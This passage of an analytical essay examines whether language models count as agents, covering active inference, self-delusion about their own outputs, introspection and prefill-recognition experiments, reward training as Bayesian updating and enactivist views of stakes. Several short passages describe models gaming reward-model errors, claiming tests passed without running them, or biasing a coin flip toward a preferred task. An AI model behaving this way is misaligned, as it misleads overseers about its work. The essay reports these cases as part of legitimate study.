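Dutta, Ramachandran and Sra (2026), in *Active Inference as Context Acquisition for AI Agents*, apply expected free energy to this loop. When a user leaves something out, an agent can guess, or it can spend tokens on a question, a search or a tool call. If it has no preference between the possible answers, a question is worth asking when

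I(x; o | a) > λ · cost(a)

Here x is what the agent doesn't know, a is the question, o is the answer, and λ is the minimum information required per unit of cost.

Dutta and colleagues test this on seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, using games based on Twenty Questions. The model has to identify a hidden item, such as an animal, by asking about attributes in a table. With 25 equally likely animals, a question that splits them into 12 and 13 provides almost one bit of information. A question whose answer is "yes" for only one animal provides about 0.24 bits on average. Because the answers are always accurate, the researchers can calculate exactly how uncertain the model should be after each answer and how many questions an ideal player would need.

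This is a good way to measure information seeking, but a model that asks sensible questions may not be calculating expected free energy. It might have learned from transcripts of the game which questions work. Dutta and colleagues present active inference as a principle for designing the part of an AI system that gathers context, and they reject a sharp separation between active inference and reinforcement learning. The game also leaves out goals, because no answer is preferred to another and only the information matters.

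### From one model to the next

On the slowest loop, Kulveit observes that if models learn about themselves from internet text, we would expect a new model to guess that it is ChatGPT, since so much of the text about chatbots concerns ChatGPT. In the podcast, he says that many other companies' models do make this mistake, although the companies try to train it out of them.

This is anecdotal, but it suggests that text by and about one model can affect another model's weights. It also shows why the condition about self-identification matters. When a competitor's model wrongly identifies itself as ChatGPT, the consequences of ChatGPT's behaviour have reached a different system.

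The existence of this loop does not show that it teaches models to change the world. Kulveit and colleagues mention work on performative prediction, which concerns predictions that influence what they predict. For example, suppose people uninfluenced by a model use one spelling of a word 60% of the time, and a model writes half of all new text. The model predicts that spelling with probability 0.6 and uses it 60% of the time, so the spelling's share in the new text is also 60%. Retraining on that text changes nothing, and the average loss stays at 0.67.

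A system that took account of its own influence would do something else. If it predicted and wrote the common spelling 82% of the time, the spelling's share of new text would rise to 71% and the average loss would fall to 0.64. Ordinary retraining doesn't find this solution, because it treats the new text as fixed and adjusts the model to fit. The two procedures are

- ordinary retraining: choose θ to minimise L(θ, D(θ_old));
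- shaping the data: choose θ to minimise L(θ, D(θ)),

where L is the loss and D is the text that exists after a model with the given weights has been in use.

The world can still move towards the model's predictions by accident. If the software always picked the more probable spelling instead of sampling, that spelling's share would rise to 80%, and the next model would learn to predict 80%. This supports Kulveit's warning that a model can pull the world towards its predictions without wanting anything. But it weakens the prediction that closing the loop would be enough to produce agents, since the loop is closed here and the model has learned nothing about influencing anyone.

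Models have become far better at acting since 2023, but developers also gave them tools and trained them on reward over that period, so the improvement doesn't confirm the prediction. Kulveit and colleagues count training on reward as a minimal version of the feedback they have in mind, but it selects for success at tasks people have chosen and therefore doesn't show what feedback would do to a system whose only aim was to predict.

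If the slow loop belongs to an agent, that agent would have to be a lineage of models, because none of the four candidates considered earlier (a single set of weights, process, character or system) lasts through the whole cycle. An essay by Leventov, which Kulveit and colleagues cite, considers the "GPT lineage" as an agent. A lineage whose outputs spread because people copy them looks a lot like biological evolution, which Beni and Friston regard as having results but no purposes. By their standard, the lineage would have a purpose only if some model in it could foresee how its outputs would affect its successors and chose those outputs for that reason.

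## Telling one's own actions from observations

A language model learns to predict text written by people who often knew things they didn't write down, so each word is evidence about what its author knew. The model's own words add no such evidence, because they depend only on the text it already had. If the model treats them as evidence anyway, it will draw conclusions they don't support.

### Two boxes

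Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, trace this mistake to the difference between observing a choice and making one. In their main example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. A model learns from recordings of experts who know where the prize is. The recordings show which box each expert opened and what was inside, but not how the expert knew.

Suppose the experts are right 90% of the time and the prize is equally likely to be in either box. Let b be the box with the prize and a the chosen box. The model now has to choose for itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half, and the software happens to pick box A. If the model treats this choice as it would an expert's, Bayes' rule gives

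P(b = A | a = A) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

Had the software picked box B, the model would have become just as confident in box B. The calculation is correct for someone watching an expert, whose choice depends on where the prize is. The model's choice was equally likely wherever the prize was, so it should count as an intervention:

P(b = A | do(a = A)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

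The model should therefore expect to find the prize half the time, and not 90% of the time.

An active inference agent needs to use the second calculation for its forecasts. If it used the first, it would expect to do well whichever box it chose and would see less reason to check. Looking inside a box before committing gives 0.69 nats of information to an agent that is 50% sure, but only 0.33 to one that has become 90% sure without good reason.

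Whether a choice is evidence of a fact depends on how the two are causally related. If a host put the prize in whichever box the player named, naming box A would guarantee that the prize was there. Fiction works this way, since a prize is in box A if the author writes that it is. Language models learn from both fiction and factual reports. A model is right to treat its own words as determining the facts when it writes a story, but not when it reports on the world.

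### How the delusion grows

Ortega and colleagues call the mistaken inference a self-delusion. Their second example shows that the next observation does not always correct it. A player repeatedly chooses among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and each of the others 25%. The expert the model imitates picks the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%.

An expert is therefore six times as likely to choose a machine if it is the best one, while the machine is only three times as likely to pay out. The table shows how one play changes the odds that the chosen machine is the best, compared with any other machine.

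| Result of the play | Own choice read as evidence | Own choice treated as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Payout | Multiplied by 18 | Multiplied by 3 |
| No payout | Multiplied by 2 | Divided by 3 |

A model that treats its choices as evidence becomes more confident in a machine by choosing it, even when the machine pays nothing. Ortega and colleagues show three runs of twenty plays in which the model treated its choices as evidence, and three in which it treated them as interventions. In the first set, it settled on the wrong machine in two of the three runs. In the second, it tried more machines and ended up mostly playing the best one in all three.

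Without feedback, nothing corrects the delusion. If the model in the two-box example has to name a box several times before opening one, then after naming A once it will name A again with probability 0.82. After naming A twice, it will be 99% sure that A is the right box. Its answers will look just like an expert's, except that half the time they will consistently favour the wrong box.

The same thing can happen in a conversation. If a person writes the first and third words of a text and a model writes the second, then in general

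P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃) ≠ P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

An ordinary sequence predictor calculates only the left-hand side, because it treats all three words as the same kind of symbol. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that has no information about who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Once the name is in its input, the model continues as if Maxwell had written the paper, because people who name an author usually know who it is.

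The two sides are equal if the text already contains everything relevant that the expert knew, because the expert's choice then adds no information. This helps explain how Lampinen and colleagues' networks could learn to experiment from recordings. The expert in those recordings started with no knowledge of each new system, and the recordings included everything it found out. Ordinary writing usually leaves out some of what the writer knew. A programmer who writes "the tests pass" has usually run the tests, but may not include the output. A model playing a programmer can write the same sentence without running the tests, and then continue as if they had passed.

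### Characters who expect too little of themselves

A simulated character may act as if it had seen things it never saw. In a related problem that Douglas and colleagues call predictor-policy incoherence, a character acts as if someone less competent were going to take over from it.

Their example is a game in which a player chooses a diamond or a heart in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, but starting with a diamond and choosing a heart later always loses. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever the player does next. A network learns from people who play at random. Those who start with a diamond win only a quarter of the time, because most of them choose a heart in a later round, so only a third of all winners started with a diamond.

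Suppose someone asks the network to play as a winner would. It starts with a diamond a third of the time, and whenever it does, it chooses two more and wins. It would win every game if it always started with a diamond, but its first move reflects how the people in its data played afterwards, not how the network itself would play. Overall, it wins two-thirds of its games.

The network in this example predicts its data perfectly, so a larger network or more of the same data wouldn't help. A character written by a pure text predictor could likewise avoid a plan that needs ten correct steps in a row, because people who try such plans usually make a mistake.

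A predictor also has to guess from the text how competent its author is, which may partly explain why planted mistakes made the models in Sinha and colleagues' experiment less accurate.

### Training on one's own actions

Ortega and colleagues suggest training a model with an expert present. The model makes its own choice, which stays in the record, and the expert then reveals what they would have chosen. Training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability, so it learns what an expert would do next after choices the model made without knowing what the expert knows. The expert must be available throughout training, because a recording doesn't contain what would have followed a different choice.

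Douglas and colleagues show that a model can also correct itself by training on the results of its own actions. If the model with the two boxes keeps a record of its guesses and their results, about half of the guesses will be right, and training on this record will teach it to predict that success rate.

Douglas and colleagues tested the idea with a small network and a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting was always the same for ten of the switches and varied for the other five. In the training data, experts who knew the full code flipped each wrong switch once and the lock opened. The network learned the ten fixed settings but could only guess at the rest, and it predicted that its guesses would work as the experts' choices had. The researchers then trained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled. The gap between its predictions of success and its real chances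 fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on their measure. It opened the lock 17.1% of the time, compared with 16.3% before, so the training had mainly made its predictions more realistic.

When a network has predictor-policy incoherence, training it on its own successes does improve its play. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond would rise from a third to a half after one round, then to two-thirds and four-fifths, and the share of games won would rise from two-thirds to 90% over the three rounds. Douglas and colleagues prove that, in games of limited length, repeating this procedure leads towards the best possible strategy, provided the network initially gives every move some chance. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds raised the average score of a network playing first from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

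These were small networks playing simple games. Douglas and colleagues expect the training that turns base models into assistants to have a similar effect, since it often uses the models' own outputs, but they didn't test this. The effect would probably depend on whether somebody checks the results. A model that is rewarded for accurate probabilities will learn to say 50% about the boxes. If raters never look inside the boxes, they might rate "it's almost certainly in A" higher than "50%".

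### What animals have and a text predictor lacks

Animals face a similar problem whenever they move, and they solve it with copies of motor commands that the brain sends to its sensory areas. If an animal turns its head 10° to the right and an object shifts 12° to the left, the brain can subtract the expected 10° and attribute the remaining 2° to the object's own movement. Even fairly simple animals have such circuits, according to Pezzulo and colleagues. Ortega and colleagues compare using these copies to treating an action as an intervention, and mention the hypothesis that the copies are why people can't tickle themselves.

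The copy and the "do" calculation both require a system to register that an act was its own, but they serve different purposes. The copy lets an animal work out which of its sensations it caused, while the calculation prevents a system from drawing false conclusions about why it acted.

A language model has no separate channel for telling its own actions from observations. Like Friston and colleagues' fish, it has to infer what it did from what it senses, because it receives the token the software picked only as input. Turn labels don't reliably show which text the model produced, since a developer can also write in the assistant's turn.

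If a model could recognise its own words, however, it wouldn't need a separate channel. Suppose that, after reading the choice of box A, the model gives a probability r to having made the choice itself, and it knows that it had no idea where the prize was. If it didn't make the choice, an expert did. Ordinary Bayesian reasoning then gives

P(b = A | a = A) = 0.9 − 0.4r

Without self-recognition the answer is 0.9, and with perfect self-recognition it is 0.5, the same as for an intervention. Ortega and colleagues don't make this argument, but it follows from their example. The example also shows that recognition alone isn't enough, because a model could recognize its own text and still be wrong about whether it had any grounds for writing it.

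### Words put in a model's mouth

The closest test in language models is in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, had the company's Claude models read a sentence and say what word came to mind, but replaced their answer with a random word, such as "bread". Text that someone else inserts into a model's reply is called a prefill. Lindsey then asked the models whether they had meant to say the word or had said it by accident, and they typically said it was an accident.

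A model could give that answer by noticing that "bread" has nothing to do with the sentence. Lindsey tested whether it also consulted its earlier internal state by altering that state. The concept of bread was represented by the difference between the network's activations when it is about to discuss bread and its average activations for other words. Lindsey added this difference to the activations for the sentence, before the inserted word. Claude Opus 4.1 then often accepted "bread" as intentional and made up a reason for having thought of it.

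Lindsey repeated the test with 50 pairs of sentences and words, using control trials that added either no concept or one unrelated to the inserted word. Adding the matching concept made the model disown the word significantly less often. Adding it only after the inserted word, while the model was reading the question about its intention, had no similar effect. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect of the models tested, though many others showed some.

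The model therefore seems to compare what it supposedly said with what it was earlier disposed to say, somewhat like the animal comparing a sensation with a prediction. This probably isn't a general ability to inspect its own thoughts. The effect was strongest when Lindsey altered a layer just over halfway through the network. In a separate test, where the model had to notice and name an added concept, the best layer was about two-thirds of the way through. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of those trials and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an added concept.

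Others have reproduced the separate test in open models. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found signs of detection in the probabilities that a Qwen model assigned to its possible answers. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) also found some evidence of introspection, but the results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel added a condition in which they did not alter the model's activations but used the prompt to tell it that it was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed the original test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. Even when they could answer that the prompt had been manipulated, they couldn't tell a manipulated prompt from altered activations.

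Singh and colleagues conclude that such models may only be detecting that something is unusual. This could also explain much of the prefill result, because a word that doesn't fit what the model was about to say is unusual. Detecting unusual words would work quite well for telling the model's own words from a stranger's, but it would fail when a stranger wrote what the model would have written, or when the software happened to pick an unlikely token.

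### How often models recognise their own text

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* (Wang, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models recognize less conspicuous insertions. The researchers used everyday questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept those a model answered the same way in all seven phrasings. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice into the model's reasoning, the start of its answer or an earlier turn, and asked the model whether the text was its own.

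Claude Opus 4.5 recognised the insertions in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they were, and never mistook its own text for an insertion. With the most helpful prompting, it recognised 95% of the insertions into its reasoning. Models rarely mentioned insertions without being asked about them. When Wang and colleagues replaced a turn in an ordinary conversation and just asked for a continuation, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever mentioned the change.

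Some of the cues were superficial. Writing style strongly affected the Claude models' answers, and hidden formatting tags that a testing program had added by mistake also affected the answers. GPT-5.2 and Gemini were more likely to claim a record of programming work as their own if the work had succeeded. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all such records, including most of its own successful ones.

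A model may also react to its own text without being asked about it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, measured entropy, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. Five chat models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 questions, and every model was more certain when reading its own. The base version of one of them, Llama-3.1-70B, showed no such difference. Chat models with about 2 billion weights showed no difference either, while those with about 70 billion showed a gap of 0.1 to 0.4 nats.

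Part of the mechanism seems to be a running measure of surprise. The network represents how unlikely its last prediction made each incoming token, and when G. and Lindsey increased this internal signal, the model became less certain about what came next. Models also use a second mechanism to answer direct questions about prefills. When asked to think of a food, Llama had usually chosen one before writing anything. If it answered freely but the researchers altered its stored record of the request to point to haggis, it could wrongly report that someone had inserted its answer. This worked in all eight subjects they tried, even when they made the change after the answer was complete.

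A model can become more certain after reading its own words without treating them as interventions. The deluded model with the two boxes, for example, becomes more certain of its next choice after reading its previous one. But it would react the same way to an expert's choice, so delusion alone doesn't explain why models respond differently to their own text. A more direct test would place the same factual claim in the model's own turn and in a message from a well-informed colleague. A model that handled its own words correctly would become more confident in the claim only after reading the colleague's message.

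### Delusions of control

Kulveit and colleagues compare a language model, which reads its own output as just more input, to a person who can't tell their own actions from outside influences. People with delusion of control, a psychiatric condition, feel that someone else is causing their movements. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that separating a model's completions from users' messages, along the lines Ortega and colleagues propose, could reduce its tendency to make things up.

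The comparison fits base models in one respect. The model with the two boxes also attributes its own act to someone else, an expert who knew where the prize was. But a person with the delusion feels that something is wrong, while the model detects no problem. The person has also lost an ability most people have, whereas a base model never had a reason to develop it, because it never received its own output as input during pretraining.

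For models trained further, the comparison fits less well. Testing one family of open models, G. and Lindsey found essentially no difference between a model's own text and other text in the base model. The difference appeared after training on example answers, but only in the assistant's turns. Training on preferences between answers extended it beyond those turns. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results then widened it, but wasn't needed to produce it. G. and Lindsey suggest that training only on the assistant's side of conversations may be enough to make the model treat that side differently.

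When these later models are wrong about authorship, they often make the opposite mistake and claim text they didn't write. Claude Opus 4.5 accepted most of the inserted arguments as its own. Pezzulo and colleagues also mention disorders in which people take responsibility for events they didn't cause. A model with this tendency could defend a claim that someone else had inserted into its reply.

It is unclear how well models can tell their own actions from observations over a long task. G. and Lindsey used short, simple prompts, and they note that an agent using tools reads its own words mixed with large amounts of text from files, websites and programs. Such an agent might write early on that a file is safe to delete, then reread that sentence fifty steps later. It would then need to know who wrote the sentence and, if it did, whether it had checked the file or only guessed.

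## Where preferences and stakes would come from

Even a language model that always recognised its own words would still need prior preferences to count as an agent under active inference. An agent acts to fulfil these preferences instead of revising them. The checklist for agency also includes having something at stake. A model could in principle get preferences from predicting text, from training on reward or from the instructions in its prompt, but it's much less obvious where stakes would come from.

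### Does a model want the next word?

Alec Tschantz suggests that a text predictor may already have preferences. In active inference, wanting a body temperature of 37°C means giving a high probability to observing 37°C, and a language model also gives some observations high probabilities. On this reading, a model given "The cat sat on" wants to observe "the mat" and writes those words so that it will observe them.

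Treating a model's output probabilities as its preferences follows the theory closely, but it makes preferences very easy to have. Suppose a model gives "mat" a probability of 0.6 and "sofa" 0.4, and the software samples from those probabilities. Over many runs, what the model writes will match its preferences. The same would be true of an untrained network that writes gibberish. Because these preferences can't go unsatisfied, they don't explain why a model behaves as it does.

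A base model's prediction can fail only if someone else writes in the text, and the model will then often just change its prediction. If a user replaces "mat" with "roof", the story continues on the roof, much as a lizard might get used to the cold. A good predictor also predicts things nobody in the text wants. For example, it may continue the accounts of a failing company with a bankruptcy.

janus sees a related difficulty. If all goal-directed behaviour comes from predictions, accurate ones alone wouldn't make an animal look after itself. The animal needs something like an optimism bias, which leads it to predict a future that goes well and then act the prediction out. janus expects that a text predictor without this bias, once its outputs affected its inputs, would act to make the world more predictable, which is a very different aim from an animal's. janus wasn't sure where animals get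 their bias, except that natural selection would favour it.

Jan Kulveit guesses that preferences come from the body. Some of an animal's senses track its own temperature, blood sugar and hormones, and the circuits that regulate these evolved long before elaborate predictive models did. The older circuits fix certain expectations, such as not being hungry, and later learning builds on them. For example, a person with a fixed expectation about body temperature comes to expect to wear a waterproof jacket when it rains. Kulveit considers that expectation something between a belief and a preference, and thinks many human biases have the same origin.

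A language model has no obvious counterpart to these circuits. It receives a sentence about hunger in the same form as a sentence about the weather, and neither contains information about the network's own state. If Kulveit is right about animals, a base model lacks the mechanism that turns predictions into desires.

Developers could try to give a model preferences. janus proposes giving it an optimism bias about human values, so that it expects things to turn out well for people and acts accordingly, but concedes that this would still require solving the whole alignment problem.

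Posttraining may already create a weak bias of this kind. In the coin-flip experiment described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually made the coin land on the side that led to its preferred task, while its base model typically didn't. Predicting that a fair coin will land the way one wants is optimism in janus's sense.

### How reward changes the probabilities

Training on reward could produce such a bias because it makes highly rewarded text more probable. In a common method, developers start from a model with probabilities π₀ and look for new probabilities π that maximise

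E_π[r(x)] − β · KL[π || π₀]

Here x is a whole text, r(x) is its reward, and E_π is an average over texts the new model writes. The KL term measures how far the new model has moved from the old one, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible result is

π\*(x) = π₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a model can give only two answers, the first with probability 0.8 and reward 0, the second with probability 0.2 and reward 2. With β = 1, the first answer keeps its weight of 0.8, and the second gets a weight of 0.2 × e², or 1.48. Dividing by their sum, 2.28, gives the second answer a probability of about 0.65. That probability would be 0.40 if β were 2 and 0.93 if β were 0.5.

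Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that without the KL term, a model's best strategy is to write the single text with the highest reward every time. They call this distribution collapse, and list studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and programming in which training on reward alone made models less fluent or more repetitive. A better reward wouldn't solve the problem, because even if some poem really were the best possible one, we wouldn't want a model that could write only that poem.

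### Reward as evidence

Korbak and colleagues interpret the formula as Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and the trained model as the posterior.

To see this in the example, imagine a critic who always approves of the second answer but approves of the first only 13.5% of the time, which is e⁻². The original model produces an answer, and we learn only that the critic approved. The probability that it was the second answer is

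0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.135) = 0.65

So the trained model writes as if it were guessing which text the critic had approved. It also minimises the same free energy as the lizard, with the text as the hidden state and the approval as the observation.

| Probability of the second answer | Average reward | KL penalty | Reward minus penalty | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 (before training) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
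| 0.65 (best result) | 1.30 | 0.47 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1.00 (collapse) | 2.00 | 1.61 | 0.39 | 1.61 |

The figures are rounded. The lowest free energy, 1.18, is the surprise of the critic's approval under the original model. The general proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) restates it for whole runs of an agent. The training objective equals a constant minus β times the divergence between π and π\*, so it is highest when the two are the same. The paper treats this result as already well known in work on control as inference.

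Korbak and colleagues connect this directly to active inference, which also treats an agent as a generative model that moves towards a desired distribution. They argue that the method works more because of the KL term than because of the reward. Maximising reward without the KL term makes models degenerate, while some methods that reduce a divergence without maximising reward work about as well.

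Real training only approximates the formula. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) points out that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result as stopping once the model has moved a certain distance. Korbak and colleagues note that no network of the given design may be able to represent the ideal posterior, and that their account doesn't yet explain how reward grows during training.

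When the world decides part of the outcome, the formula can also give probabilities that training cannot reach. Suppose a model bets on a fair coin and gets a reward of 2 for winning and 0 for losing. With β = 1, the formula raises the probability of winning from 0.5 to 0.88, but the model can change only its own part of the run, not how a real coin lands. In the Claude experiment, the model wrote the coin's result itself, so it could write a winning result.

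### Is a tilted prediction a preference?

The Bayesian reading is mathematically correct, and it gives active inference a natural way to describe posttraining. But I don't think it shows whether the trained model wants anything, because very different systems can produce the same probabilities.

For instance, a developer could leave the original model unchanged and put the critic between it and the user. The software would discard each answer the critic rejected and have the model generate another. It would need 3.2 attempts on average, and the user would see the second answer 65% of the time, as before. Korbak and colleagues discuss this kind of filtering as another way to sample from a posterior. The network hasn't acquired a preference in this arrangement, so any preference would belong to the critic or to the system as a whole.

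Any change in a model's probabilities also counts as reward training for some reward. One can always define

r(x) = β · ln(π_new(x) / π₀(x))

and the formula will turn the old model into the new one. If a company trained its model on more recent newspapers and the second answer rose from 0.2 to 0.65 because journalists now used it more, the same difference in reward would describe the change. Nobody would conclude that the model had come to want the newer phrase.

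The formula also merges forecasts and preferences, which active inference needs to keep separate. After reward training, a probability of 0.65 could mean that an answer is common, that raters like it, or both. A model that had only that number couldn't plan like a person who expects to drink too much on an evening out and so takes less cash.

A large network may represent more than its output probabilities show. If a trained model predicts that most people would give one answer to a question but gives a different answer itself, it is keeping the forecast and the preference separate, at least to that extent. A stronger test would block the model's usual way of getting a result it favours and check whether it finds another way. The coin-flip result is interesting here because developers don't usually reward a model for what it writes in a user's message.

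Goals set in a prompt pass some of these tests more easily. A character told to win a game can look for a new strategy when the first one fails, and can predict defeat while still trying to avoid it. But although the goal can persist through obstacles in the game, the next user can replace it with a single sentence. An employee's goals at work are somewhat similar because they can also be changed by instruction, but the employee has other reasons for working.

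It is also unclear whose preferences a reward reflects. In two studies cited by Korbak and colleagues, human raters agreed only 68% and 72% of the time. The reward comes from a second model trained to predict such judgements, and a language model may learn to exploit that model's mistakes, so it could end up favouring text that no rater prefers.

### Norms of one's own

Enactivists, who hold that minds grow out of the activity by which living things keep themselves alive, would say that all of this overlooks the main requirement for agency. In their view, a real agent has preferences and is also the source of the standards by which its actions go well or badly.

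Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, ask how engineers could build an artificial agent with preferences and stakes. They begin with two properties of living things, autonomy and adaptivity. Autonomy here means that a system's processes sustain one another, as they do in a cell. Enactivists call such a system precarious because each process would break down without the others. Adaptivity means that the system detects when it is heading towards breakdown and changes what it is doing in time. Sugar is good for a bacterium and certain poisons are bad for it because of how its own chemistry works, regardless of any observer.

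Building a machine with a metabolism is extremely difficult, but habits could give a robot norms without one. A habit such as smoking or drinking coffee every morning keeps itself going because the bodily processes behind it depend on repetition, and it will fade if the person stops. It need not help the person survive, and smoking makes survival less likely. A robot with habits like these could judge situations by whether they allowed its habits to continue.

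Language models have stable patterns of behaviour too, but most of these patterns don't depend on repetition. A model that tends to open its replies with a compliment will still tend to do so after a year of disuse, because its weights haven't changed. A pattern within one conversation is slightly closer to a habit. A character that starts speaking in rhyme may go on rhyming because the text already rhymes, and it could stop once the earlier verses drop out of the model's context window. This is a very weak form of self-maintenance, and nothing suggests that the character evaluates anything by whether it lets the rhyming continue.

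Kiverstein and colleagues think active inference could supply the mathematics for such an agent. Their example is a simulated bacterium, built by Tschantz and others, which either runs forwards or tumbles to a new heading. It tumbles as long as doing so provides new information, and runs when it expects to find more food. Falling free energy is its signal that things are going well. This is a good model of adaptive behaviour, but the researchers gave the simulated bacterium its preference for food, and it doesn't starve if it chooses badly. Kiverstein and colleagues present it as a model of the behaviour, not of biological autonomy, and say that the full formal models have yet to be built.

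### Three conditions for an agent

Barandiaran and Almendros apply a similar standard directly to language models. They use a 2009 definition of an agent as a self-maintaining system that regulates its interactions with its environment by norms that come from its own needs. To count as an agent, a system must meet all three conditions below.

| Condition | Why a bacterium meets it | Their verdict on language models |
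|---|---|---|
| Individuality: it produces or sustains itself and so marks itself off from its surroundings | Its metabolism makes its own parts and its membrane | Not met |
| Normativity: its own organisation determines what is good or bad for it | It needs some chemicals, and others destroy it | Not met |
| Interactional asymmetry: it is the source of its interactions, not just one side of them | It swims towards sugar and absorbs it | Partly met |

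On individuality, Barandiaran and Almendros point out that people build and maintain language models, and that it is hard to say what counts as the system. The hardware would run just as well without the network. Reward training complicates this slightly, since a model's own attempts help determine its weights. But developers run that process, and a model in use doesn't have to do anything to keep its weights intact.

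On normativity, they argue that a model faces no risk of decay and that the loss function, which defines what counts as an error, comes from outside. They also claim that a model never realises it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it to. This is too strong, because models sometimes correct errors in their reasoning without being told about them. But the point about risk doesn't depend on that claim, since a calculator could become more reliable by checking its own sums and still have nothing to lose.

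Asymmetry is the condition on which they concede the most. They regard a language model as basically reactive, because a prompt starts it and it then simply runs to the next output. But each output becomes part of the next input, so the model can influence what it does later, and the software that turns models into "agents" increases this effect. They compare the opposite case to a hospital patient whose needs are met entirely by a nurse's actions rather than the patient's own.

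Barandiaran and Almendros call what models produce "purpose-structured", meaning that the text has the shape of purposeful activity because the models learned from people who had purposes. They also acknowledge that their verdict depends on their theory. If having a mind means drawing inferences from representations of the world, it is hard to deny that language models can be agents. Anyone who starts from that view will want an argument for the first two conditions, and the example of the bacterium isn't enough, because it shows that some agents maintain themselves but not that all agents must.

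Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, describe agency as a continual effort to relieve tensions, each of which leads to another. An animal moves to find food, and moving makes it hungry. Conversation also involves tension, because people depend on one another and can embarrass, exploit or exclude one another. In a job interview, an applicant chooses each word with something at stake, whereas a language model could produce the same words without needing the job.

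### The control centre and the bacterium

Friston might answer that the free energy principle already accounts for needs, because an organism expects to be fed and so finds hunger surprising. The philosopher Kathryn Nave thinks this explanation fails. According to Penguin Random House's summary of her 2025 book, *A Drive to Survive*, the principle applies to any stable object, so it can't explain what is special about the purposes of living things.

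Nave (2022) gives a good example in *Every body's gotta eat*, the doctoral thesis that preceded the book: the control centre of Britain's electricity network, which keeps the voltage on its main lines at 400 kilovolts. The centre forecasts demand and can have a power station in Wales release water from a mountain reservoir before people put their kettles on. It even depends, in a way, on its own success, because it runs on electricity and would lose power and stop if it failed for long enough.

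But if someone restored the power, the control centre would carry on as before, because its copper wires and silicon chips don't fall apart when the current stops. A bacterium's enzymes and membrane, however, break down without the activity they make possible, and feeding the remains won't bring the bacterium back. Drawing on theoretical biology, Nave proposes that an organism's parts direct the flow of energy through it, and that this flow continually rebuilds those parts. She calls this arrangement closure of constraints.

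This requirement is stricter than the one Kiverstein and colleagues use. Nave argues that mutually dependent processes aren't enough, because the water cycle has those. Evaporation and rain sustain each other, but few people now think the weather has goals. If she is right, robots with self-sustaining habits might not qualify either.

A language model is like the control centre in this respect. Its weights can sit on a disk for years before a computer loads them and continues from a saved conversation. The weights can also be copied, and destroying one copy leaves the others unaffected.

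In the Brain Inspired interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (2026), Nave adds that an AI system can't change its own objective function, so its possible responses stay within limits that somebody else set. This argument seems weaker than her physical one. After training, an AI system need not be running an objective function, and it isn't clear that people can change theirs either. They can change their plans and even their values, but they can't decide to stop needing oxygen.

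Nave objects to treating free energy as a foundation for life and mind, not to using active inference to describe how systems regulate themselves. She thinks it useful to have one set of equations for both control and inference. An engineer can therefore accept her argument and still build active inference agents, but can't claim that the equations give those agents needs.

### Preferences from outside

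The most obvious reply in defense of machine agency is that animals didn't choose their preferences either. On Kulveit's account, evolution fixed the expectation of not being hungry before any particular animal was born. If a preference has to originate inside the agent, then a lizard's liking for warmth doesn't qualify any more than a model's liking for polite answers does.

Enactivists can answer that they care about what sustains a norm now, not where it came from. Sugar is good for a bacterium now because the bacterium would die without food. A language model that gives a rude answer doesn't begin to break down. Its developers might eventually withdraw it, but that would be their decision.

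That answer works for hunger but less well for other preferences. Breeders gave sheepdogs their urge to herd because it was useful to farmers. A pet sheepdog that rounds up children in a park gains no food or safety, yet the urge is plainly the dog's own. Young dogs herd before they have had time to form a habit, so the urge can't be explained as a habit that sustains itself. A preference can therefore come from outside the animal, do nothing for its survival and still be its own.

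A committed enactivist will say that the sheepdog's preference counts because the sheepdog is alive. On that account, the particular preference no longer has to be connected to staying alive.

### Agency without survival

One can also accept everything Nave says about life and deny that it applies to agency. People sometimes act against their own survival, as hunger strikers do. Enactivists usually explain this by adding norms that come from a person's habits and social identity, as Barandiaran and Almendros do when they mention wanting to write a good philosophy paper. Once these norms can outweigh the body's needs, it becomes harder to insist that only something with such needs could have them.

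Two copies of the same program could each be playing to win at chess, one of them on a computer that will erase it if it loses. If the program has no information about this, the copies make the same moves for the same internal reasons. If stakes made the difference between an agent and a mere mechanism, only the copy facing erasure would be an agent, which seems wrong. Nave can avoid this result because being erased isn't the same as having to rebuild oneself continuously, so by her standard neither copy is an agent. But that standard comes close to making "agent" another word for "organism", and we would still need a different word for a system that forms plans and pursues them.

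A better argument for stakes is that they explain why outcomes matter *to* a system. A thirsty animal that finds no water suffers damage, while a chess program that loses has only failed to reach a state that someone defined as winning. This difference may be very important for questions about welfare or meaning. It's much less useful for predicting what a system will do, because a program with no needs could still work hard to satisfy firm preferences.

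## Tool-using characters judged condition by condition

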